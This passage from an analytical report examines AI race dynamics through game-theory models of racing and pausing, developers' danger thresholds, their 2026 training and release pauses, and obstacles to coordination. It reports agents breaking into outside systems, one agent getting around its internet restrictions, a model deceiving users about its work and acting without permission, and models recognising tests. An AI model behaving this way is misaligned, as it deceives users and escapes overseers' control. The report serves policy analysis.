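With the same values and a constant hazard of 0.9, a company gets 0.400 from pacing. Cheating gets it 0.345 if its rival notices at once and starts racing too, and 0.417 if the rival never notices. If the rival takes long enough to notice, cheating becomes worthwhile and the trust problem turns into a prisoner's dilemma, even with no change in the companies' technology, profits or attitudes.

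The temptation may be greater for real developers than for those in the model, where a hidden capability earns nothing until the company deploys it. A real developer can use a hidden AI system to speed up its own research. The model also assumes that a hidden capability endangers nobody before deployment, but OpenAI's agents did damage before any release.

Similarly, in the July model, if companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, each may expect to lose so much ground by stopping first that it never stops, which makes disaster certain. With perfect visibility, this can't happen in the model if the danger eventually outweighs the gain from further progress.

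Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company is unsure whether its rival is rational or would race no matter what. If the companies have little trust that the other is rational, they always race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

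Better visibility doesn't always help, because it can tempt each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. In the intermediate case, faster detection can therefore make early stopping impossible at first, then possible again once detection is fast enough. A modest improvement in monitoring might do nothing, or even some harm, unless the companies also agree on who stops first or stop at the same time.

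This helps reconcile these models with the earlier warning about information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how close their rivals are, but they choose their safety levels only once and can't reward restraint. In the later models, companies can respond after learning whether a rival has kept going. Evidence of restraint therefore seems much more useful than a ranking of companies by capability, although a measure of capability that rivals can check may provide both.

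### How strong is the pressure?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the pressure to race and divide it into parts. In Gan's model, three laboratories advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable, while safety research gets a fixed 5%.

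A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. For a racing laboratory it is

hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories and *r* is the monthly discount rate, meaning how much less money is worth if it arrives a month later. The contest sensitivity *κ* measures how much an earlier arrival improves a laboratory's odds of winning the main commercial prize, and *π* is now the share of the industry's value that the prize represents. With three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25%, a sensitivity of 7.5% and a prize share of one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. It has three parts:

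- 0.25 points because later profits are worth less
- 0.5 points because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds
- 7.5 points because arriving earlier takes the prize from someone else

A single rule for all the laboratories, chosen to maximise their joint profits, would have a hurdle of only 0.25%, because joint profits include the danger to every laboratory and don't rise when one laboratory wins the prize instead of another.

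| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to the end of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

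Removing the contest while laboratories still ignore two thirds of the danger from their own research closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If they already count all of that danger, removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a laboratory that ignores some of the danger is also more willing to compete for the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

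These results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how decisive the contest must be to explain that choice. He didn't measure how decisive it actually is. If it were half as decisive, the laboratories would spend only 8% of their computing power on capability research, and the risk would be 49%.

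The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. With a 25% risk at full speed, it explains 44% of a much smaller gap, averaged over both orders. If the risk is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed behaviour, however strong the contest is. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, but those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed race, so they should be lower than the full-speed risk used in the model.

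The common rule would nearly halt capability research. The version limited to 12 months of extra delay is closer to what developers and governments might consider, but it still leaves a 47% risk under these assumptions.

The risk in this race also rises with the number of laboratories, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. However, each laboratory in the comparison keeps its own computing power, so adding one also increases the total computing power in the race.

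In Gan's model, safety improvements lose part of their effect because the laboratories respond by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% after the laboratories sped up. They speed up because better safety research leaves less danger for an extra month of waiting to remove. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster safety progress encourages restraint because it lets companies move faster without taking any risk.

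Gan finds that open source could slow the race as much as a common rule, provided that every laboratory immediately publishes everything it learns about capabilities. No laboratory could then get ahead, even by cutting precautions, so there would be no reward for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to imply the opposite because teams in its model can still get ahead by cutting precautions, and a leading team with no lead takes none. Real releases are late and incomplete, which would restore some of the competition. Gan's model also counts only the danger from misaligned AI, not from people who would misuse what the laboratories published.

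### Where the models may mislead

Most of these models have a single winner, or at least a single main prize. The AI market hasn't worked that way so far. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly even when its models had weakened relative to its rivals', so second place can still pay very well. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger reward for second place means lower enmity and therefore more safety. In Tan's worked example, the suicide region disappears if the loser keeps at least 44% of the AGI's value.

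Tan proposes deliberately creating such a second prize through agreements to share windfall profits, and holding whoever deploys an unsafe system liable. Liability raises the cost of leading but not of following, so it doesn't cancel out when a developer compares the two. It can work only if the developer expects to be around to pay, so it is better suited to disasters that courts and companies would survive.

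Developers may also misjudge how large or decisive the prize is, or overestimate their chances of winning it. If two companies compete for a $100 billion prize and each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, together they will act as if there were $140 billion to win. The models mostly rule out such mistakes by assuming that everyone knows the payoffs, so they could understate how hard overconfident companies would race.

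A similar problem arises when companies disagree about the danger. In the September model, a company that put the effective hazard at 0.4 would race whatever its rival did, while one that put it at 1.2 would want to slow down. The more worried company can't solve this by proving that it has stopped, because its rival would race anyway. They would first have to agree on the evidence of danger, which is harder to obtain when models can recognize that they are being tested.

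Competition can also improve safety, but the models usually leave this out because they treat safety as something that only slows a developer down. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that drove well but crashed often. If only safe systems perform well in the market, the safety tax is small or negative. The models are therefore too pessimistic about faults that developers and customers notice quickly. Market pressure doesn't help with a fault that stays hidden until after the race, which is the kind Cotra worries about.

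### Should a developer race anyway?

People who favour racing usually start from the claim that rivals won't stop. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of this claim to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. If the claim is true, the models mostly support racing. It is the best response to a rival who is certain to race in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust problem, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that it is the best response to such a rival.

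But a developer that says its rivals will race can cause them to race. In the example with a 30% risk of disaster, B holds back if it is 90% sure that A will hold back, and races if it is only 85% sure. A speech by A's chief executive about the need to win could lower B's confidence by that much. This is the best of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's arguments against racing, because it applies even if A is right that B is currently racing, as long as B would hold back if A did.

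In their other two arguments, they dispute the payoffs. If racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit, a supposed prisoner's dilemma may be a trust problem. And if the winner wouldn't dominate the loser, a developer loses less by holding back than advocates fear. Suppose the loser's payoff is 1.5 instead of 0, one racer creates a 30% risk of disaster, and two create a 50% risk. If B races, A averages 1.05 by holding back and 1.0 by racing, so A should hold back even if B never will.

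Those numbers were chosen to make the point, and advocates can reply with different ones. Tan reports that Aschenbrenner thinks rigorous safety testing would put America at too great a disadvantage in its race with China. If losing meant permanent domination by a hostile government, it might be about as bad as a disaster. This argument is stronger for states than for American companies, which share a legal system and can expect to survive a rival's success.

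Some developers also say that they are racing because they are safer than the others. Tan attributes versions of this argument to Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. It adds a term to the comparison between leading and following, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

premium = *D* × (*π* for one's own system − *π* for the rival's)

In the earlier example, where disaster costs 200, a developer that thinks its system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70% gets a premium of 20. Deployment costs 10, so the developer would deploy first even if its system had no commercial value. The premium also grows with the size of the disaster, so the developers most worried about AI could race hardest.

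As in Karnofsky's deployment problem, deploying early to preempt a less safe rival works only if the developer really is safer and deploying first would stop the rival. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. Even the one that is right may not be justified in going much faster, because if it is safer as a result of taking more time, it loses that advantage by hurrying to deploy first.

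A laboratory can reduce the risk by holding back alone. In Gan's model of three laboratories, when one nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about 27% of what the same restriction would achieve if it bound all three, and the laboratory that holds back gives up most of its chance at the prize. If the prize were small enough compared with what every laboratory earns anyway, the rivals could respond to a small cutback by one laboratory by speeding up.

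## What have developers done at their own danger thresholds?

The largest developers have published rules for what they will do as their models become more dangerous. By late 2026 some models had reached the danger levels described in those rules, so the developers' promises can be compared with what they did while rivals were close behind.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, names four capability thresholds. For each, it separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what the company thinks every frontier developer should do.

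| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present filters, access controls and security, or improve them | A strong argument that use or theft of the model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses | The same argument, but covering well-funded groups |
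| Having enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that the models won't do this |
| Automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up | Security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review | A strong argument covering users, thieves, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

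The thresholds for sabotage and automated research cover internal use. Anthropic expects sabotage to be a risk mainly inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. It promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than earlier ones. The company could already be using the model when the analysis is published.

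Anthropic will consider the research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider it crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, to two years' progress in one, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

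METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, just below this threshold, with a confidence interval that extends well above it. But the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. METR's ratio may be too high for that comparison because growth in its baseline period may have been unusually slow.

The July revision also made the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic won't count it as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress run out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It argues that progress might well then continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway improvement, but it means AI could be doing most of the research before the rule applies.

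### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy or store a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold or if the stronger safeguards for that threshold were in place. The changelog describes this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The commitment applied regardless of what anyone else did.

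Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation hadn't yet arisen. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment only in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold:

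- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safeguards. It will then delay until its own are at least as good.

Under the policy, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, the situation most likely to tempt a company to cut corners. In the previous section's terms, Anthropic has promised to cooperate in a trust problem only if it sees strong evidence that everyone else is cooperating. Such evidence is scarce. OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

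Anthropic can still pause in other situations, and a revision in April made this explicit. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals would create the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

GovAI, a research organisation, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that admitting such limits is better than keeping commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

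Anthropic had revised its promises before. In 2023 it said it would define the safeguard level called ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without having fully met that promise. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Both accounts can be true, because a company doesn't break a rule if it changes the rule before reaching the threshold, but a rule that is so easy to change doesn't restrain the company much.

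### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

The framework gives less detail about those safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework didn't yet specify the response to Critical capabilities. For High cyber capability, the response includes security controls, protection against misuse by customers and, probably, safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use.

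OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Soon afterwards, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards for internal use. If it hadn't, it broke its own rule for High, the lower of its two levels, and did so inside the company, where outsiders would have had little chance of noticing.

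Under OpenAI's framework, the company may also change its requirements if another laboratory releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). It must announce any such change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Before revising the framework, OpenAI had said it wouldn't release any model above medium risk. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the older scale rated the risk that remained after safeguards, while the newer one rates the model's abilities.

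Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its danger thresholds critical capability levels. Under its September 2025 revision, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels. For the levels at which AI could greatly accelerate AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use. The framework presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because they do much less good if other developers don't adopt them.

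All three companies therefore keep the option of responding to less careful rivals. OpenAI can relax a requirement after a rival's release, while Anthropic's promise to delay may never apply.

### The main decisions

| Date | Developer and its concern | What it held back | For how long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic feared setting off a race | The first release of Claude | About six months | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
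| February to June 2026 | Anthropic worried about Mythos's hacking ability | General release | About four months | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched an early version on one AISI test |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic's models had reached real systems during tests | Some cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | OpenAI paused some of its training |
| August 2026 | OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating | Training of models meant for deployment, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the former, until 28 August for the latter | Anthropic had also paused some training |
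| September 2026 | OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity | Its advanced cyber abilities, from most users | Open-ended | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| September 2026 | Meta cited safety and security | A Muse model | Unclear | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September 2026 | One of OpenAI's agents had got past its internet restrictions | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
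| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users and exceeded its instructions | The model's planned release | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead | Google released several Gemini 4 models |
| 30 September 2026 | Google was introducing its new top model | General access to Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | OpenAI had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November 2026 | Anthropic wanted better security, alignment and protection against misuse | The next model's first training stage, some general releases and some internal use | At least six weeks for training and 14 days for capability research | Google released Gemini 4 Neon |

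Claude's delayed first release came before any of these companies had published a framework, so no rule required it.

Mythos Preview was a harder test because Anthropic could have sold a model ahead of its competitors'. The company gave selected organisations access but held off on a general release until June, when it launched Claude Fable 5, a related model with stricter safeguards. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

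### OpenAI at its highest level

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, which it was still testing internally. On 18 August, it cited this possibility and the Hugging Face incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as reasons for strengthening its safeguards throughout training.

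OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, it used the time to harden its research environments and monitor them more widely. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its framework.

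OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, its highest level, on 1 September and began giving a limited set of organisations access two days later. This was its first release of a model at that level, and it came 27 days after the company said it couldn't rule that level out. Wider access followed, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the model's full abilities.

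This was to be expected from the framework, which calls for safeguards at its Critical level rather than a halt. A filter that blocks cyber requests is also a sensible response to misuse by customers, but it does little about what the model might do inside OpenAI. The August changes to training and monitoring matter more for that danger.

Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. thezvi says the pause also covered inference (running the models). OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It was OpenAI's second training pause in about two months, which suggests that the August safeguards hadn't been enough.

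### The model OpenAI cancelled

That pause didn't cover GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted by thezvi, that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

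OpenAI cancelled the release, which is the clearest case of a developer giving up a finished model because of its behaviour. But the cancellation didn't change the level of capability OpenAI would accept. The company hoped to train later GPT-6 models from the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that unsafe products don't sell. A model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions annoys customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel it. Cotra worries about models that customers would be happy with, and the cancellation is no evidence of what OpenAI would do with one of those.

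thezvi proposed that Anthropic should respond by holding back its own top models until the end of the year. He made exceptions for an upgrade from OpenAI, or for another company plausibly catching up with Claude Opus 5.5, which he thought had a clear edge at the time. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about six weeks later. By then Google had started releasing its Gemini 4 models, so the exception may have applied. Restraint that depends on every rival can end as soon as one of them moves.

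### Google, Meta and DeepSeek

Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model. It then released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an opinionated account hostile to Amodei's proposals. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on an index of coding agents. The restriction on Argon evidently didn't slow the rest of the series much. The same account quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

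Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. A month earlier, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, a Muse model had broken into another company's systems after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published no safety test results with its R1 model in January 2025, but included some in a journal article that September. When a company publishes neither danger thresholds nor test results at release, outsiders can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold, so they can't compare its record with other developers'.

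### Anthropic's November decisions

Anthropic announced three kinds of restraint on 30 November, and several headlines merged them into one. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* separates them more clearly:

- The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. Smaller research projects continue.
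- It postponed the general release of some advanced models that hadn't met its standards. Tech Trenches says this hold lasts until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse.
- It limited internal use of one model while testing continued, and introduced the 14-day wait before new frontier models can work on capability research.

Amodei said the training delay wasn't a response to a safety incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred. If so, it differs from the pauses in the summer and in September, which all followed something going wrong. He also wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by ..." (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

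Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is using the delay to move more than 100 others. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Before using major new training methods, it is also checking whether they are safe and whether people can monitor the resulting models.

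These measures are better evidence of intent than a date, since moving that many people away from building models is itself a setback for the developer. But the delay is less of a setback than it sounds, because research continues on a smaller scale. If researchers find better training methods in the meantime, the January run can use them, and the next model will be less than six weeks behind where it would have been.

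The rule's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's last two major releases of the autumn, on 22 September and 9 November, were 48 days apart, so a 14-day wait would take up about 30% of the time between them. With a 60-day wait, Anthropic might often have a newer model before the previous one was allowed to help with capability research.

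Anthropic's published policy didn't clearly require any of this. The company acted without establishing either that it was far ahead or that all its rivals were careful, and the February change didn't stop it from pausing alone. A company can therefore be more cautious than its rules require, though it can drop that extra caution whenever it chooses.

### How many delays were there?

The table's decisions sort into four groups. Some count more than once, because a single announcement can cover both training and use.

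| What the developer held back | Decisions | Longest delay of known or announced length |
|---|---|---|
| External release, in whole or part | 7 | About six months |
| Training | 4 | At least six weeks |
| Internal use | 3 | 14 days |
| A level of capability, for good | 0 | None |

The seven release decisions concerned Claude in 2022, Mythos, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra, Argon, Muse, and the newer models Anthropic held back in November. OpenAI and Anthropic each made two of the training decisions. Of the three decisions on internal use, Anthropic made two, and the third was OpenAI's September pause.

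There are few known cases, and they wouldn't include delays that companies kept quiet. In these cases, restrictions have been shorter the closer they came to the work of building the next model. Companies have kept models from customers for months, but have barred their use in the companies' own capability research for only two weeks. This fits the earlier argument about incentives, because a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to get ahead.

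### Did developers race forward?

In 2026, OpenAI stopped training twice, and Anthropic postponed its next model while rivals were close behind. Taken literally, Cotra's assumption that companies race forward without pausing was wrong about that year, and competition does not make every pause impossible.

Her assumption, though, was about whether companies would stop before their models could defeat all of humanity, and the strongest models of 2026 probably couldn't. Anthropic's delay comes closest to being evidence against that assumption, because Amodei ties its end to progress on safety, but it began at a lower level of capability and may last only six weeks.

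The record better fits the rule of thumb implied by Greenblatt's plans, which is that a developer without government help can wait about as long as its lead lasts. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart and are typically 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

Each pause was also meant to lead to a stronger model. Amodei says so in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects Anthropic to discover this in time, or to stop if it did. Amodei's promise depends on evidence about safety, which is harder to get when models know they are being tested.

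Developers in 2026 were therefore less reckless than Magma, the company in Cotra's story, but they moved in the same direction. They slowed down when something broke or when they wanted better safeguards, then continued. The safety of this approach depends on each pause lasting until the safeguards have caught up. If Anthropic extended its delay in January, that would be good evidence that the pauses last long enough, because the company would be giving up more of its lead than it had planned.

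### Who can check?

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its pause had happened, since outsiders did not see the original November date and will not see training begin. Anthropic also decides by itself when its safety work is good enough.

The best evidence in Anthropic's favour is that it disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts that something really was moved. But the prospectus is evidence only of the delay, not of whether the safeguards will be adequate when it ends. Anthropic's risk reports are also limited as evidence, because the company decides what goes in them. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

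Outsiders can verify some kinds of restraint more easily than others. Customers know whether they can use a model and can test whether GPT-6 Astra refuses cyber requests, but they can't see whether a training run has stopped or which model the company's researchers are using. Release decisions, the most common kind in the table, are therefore the easiest to verify, although they do the least to slow scaling.

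Evaluators working inside the companies could check the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised them employee-like access, but thezvi says the companies haven't fully delivered it, partly to protect their trade secrets.

Disclosure can also depend on outside pressure. KTVU reports that a Gemini model broke into three companies in May and that Google revealed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. If companies disclose incidents late, the public record probably also omits cases in which a company found a problem and carried on. It may also omit some cases in which a company held back without saying so, but companies have less reason to hide those.

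### Do the delays serve commercial ends?

Companies sometimes withhold models for reasons that have little to do with danger. Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024 and never released it. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training the model and used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Large models cost more to run, so Anthropic had little reason to sell the new Opus if Sonnet could do most of the same work. It charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. Bloomberg, by contrast, reported disappointing results from large training runs at all three leading laboratories.

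Critics also point to the timing of Anthropic's announcements. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company called for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed confidentially to go public. Amodei published his November essay eleven days after trading began. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic released the products that earn it money now, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, while Amodei was calling for a slower pace.

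The timing is suspicious but doesn't show that the delay is insincere. Anthropic told investors before the listing that the delay could reduce its revenue, which would be an odd way to raise the share price. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei also wrote of "costly delays". The motives are probably mixed. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI in September as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left for a rival's better model.

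A commercial motive matters mainly because it makes developers' past decisions a weaker guide to their future ones. When safety and profit both favour a delay, we can't tell which the developer would choose if they conflicted. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved badly in ways that customers would notice, and Anthropic's training delay left its current products on sale. The four-month restriction on Mythos is stronger evidence because Anthropic gave up sales of a model that people wanted, although it could still use the model itself.

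## Why is coordination weak, and what could strengthen it?

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed slower AI development in September 2026. Their companies signed an accord with the White House later that month, but it did not limit how fast they could develop AI. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the companies had named a model it would delay. Anthropic named one in November, acting on its own.

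Some of this may be insincere. But even a company that wants to slow down together with its rivals faces several obstacles.

### Rivals can't see each other's work

Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has stopped training or which models its staff are using. Its data centres keep drawing power during a pause, because they also serve customers.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position in July as a prisoner's dilemma. At least one company's stated position fits a trust problem better. Lawfare quotes a market leader as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nobody has yet built a reliable way to verify that developers have slowed down or paused, and race models suggest that hidden progress can turn a trust problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

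Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the US to speed up work on technology that lets parties who distrust each other check whether an agreement is being kept. They aren't sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but they argue that without preparation the government won't have the option of doing it well.

### Agreements to slow down may be illegal

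If five developers agreed to wait six months before training their next models, the agreement would look a lot like a cartel. Customers would get weaker products in the meantime, and none of the five would have to fear losing business to the others.

The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that opponents could challenge these agreements under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, as deals between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection because it was written for joint research rather than agreements to do less research.

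Antitrust law could also deter milder forms of cooperation. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage joint safety testing, information sharing and resource pooling, even when they are clearly beneficial.

It is hard to know how much of the companies' hesitation comes from legal concerns. Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from pausing on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did, but a company that would rather keep going can use it as a respectable excuse. A statute would remove most of the problem, because companies obeying the same law don't need an agreement with one another.

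### Washington and Beijing

A US law wouldn't bind China, and neither government wants to be the one to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Beijing called the proposals fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, described them as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance.

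Amodei gave Beijing some grounds for suspicion by writing that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. In a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci objects that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after such language. He suggests that both sides start from what they stand to lose.

The usual American argument against slowing down is that China would carry on at the same speed and overtake the US. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US. Chinese developers follow by training on the outputs of American models, copying methods that have already worked and benefiting from leaks.

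By this estimate, China would be about seven months further behind without American progress. If US companies held finished models back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead, though according to ChinaTalk they probably wouldn't eliminate it. China is short of chips, and each step up in capability takes several times more computing power, so a developer that gives up a large share of its computers is set back less than one might expect.

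These estimates weaken the argument that America would lose its lead if it slowed down alone, though they are rough and depend on how the slowdown works. Delaying releases is the safest option for America's lead, but it does the least about internal deployment and wouldn't protect a secret model from theft.

### Open models

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can't recall it or switch it off, and users can often remove its safeguards. Since Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models, ChinaTalk's figure of 6 to 7 months is a rough guide to how long only a few American companies have a new ability.

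An agreement among those companies would therefore delay misuse for a limited time. The delay would be longer if the agreement also slowed frontier development, because open-weight developers would have less to copy. Loss of control is somewhat different, because running a large population of agents takes many computers even if the model is free. Few organisations can supply those computers, and governments can find and regulate these organisations more easily than they can find people who have downloaded a model.

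### The most optimistic developer decides

Even without secrecy or greed, developers can disagree about whether the same system is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several parties can each take an action that affects everyone, and each must judge from imperfect evidence whether the action is worthwhile. The party with the most favourable estimate decides for all of them, because the others can't prevent the action by holding back.

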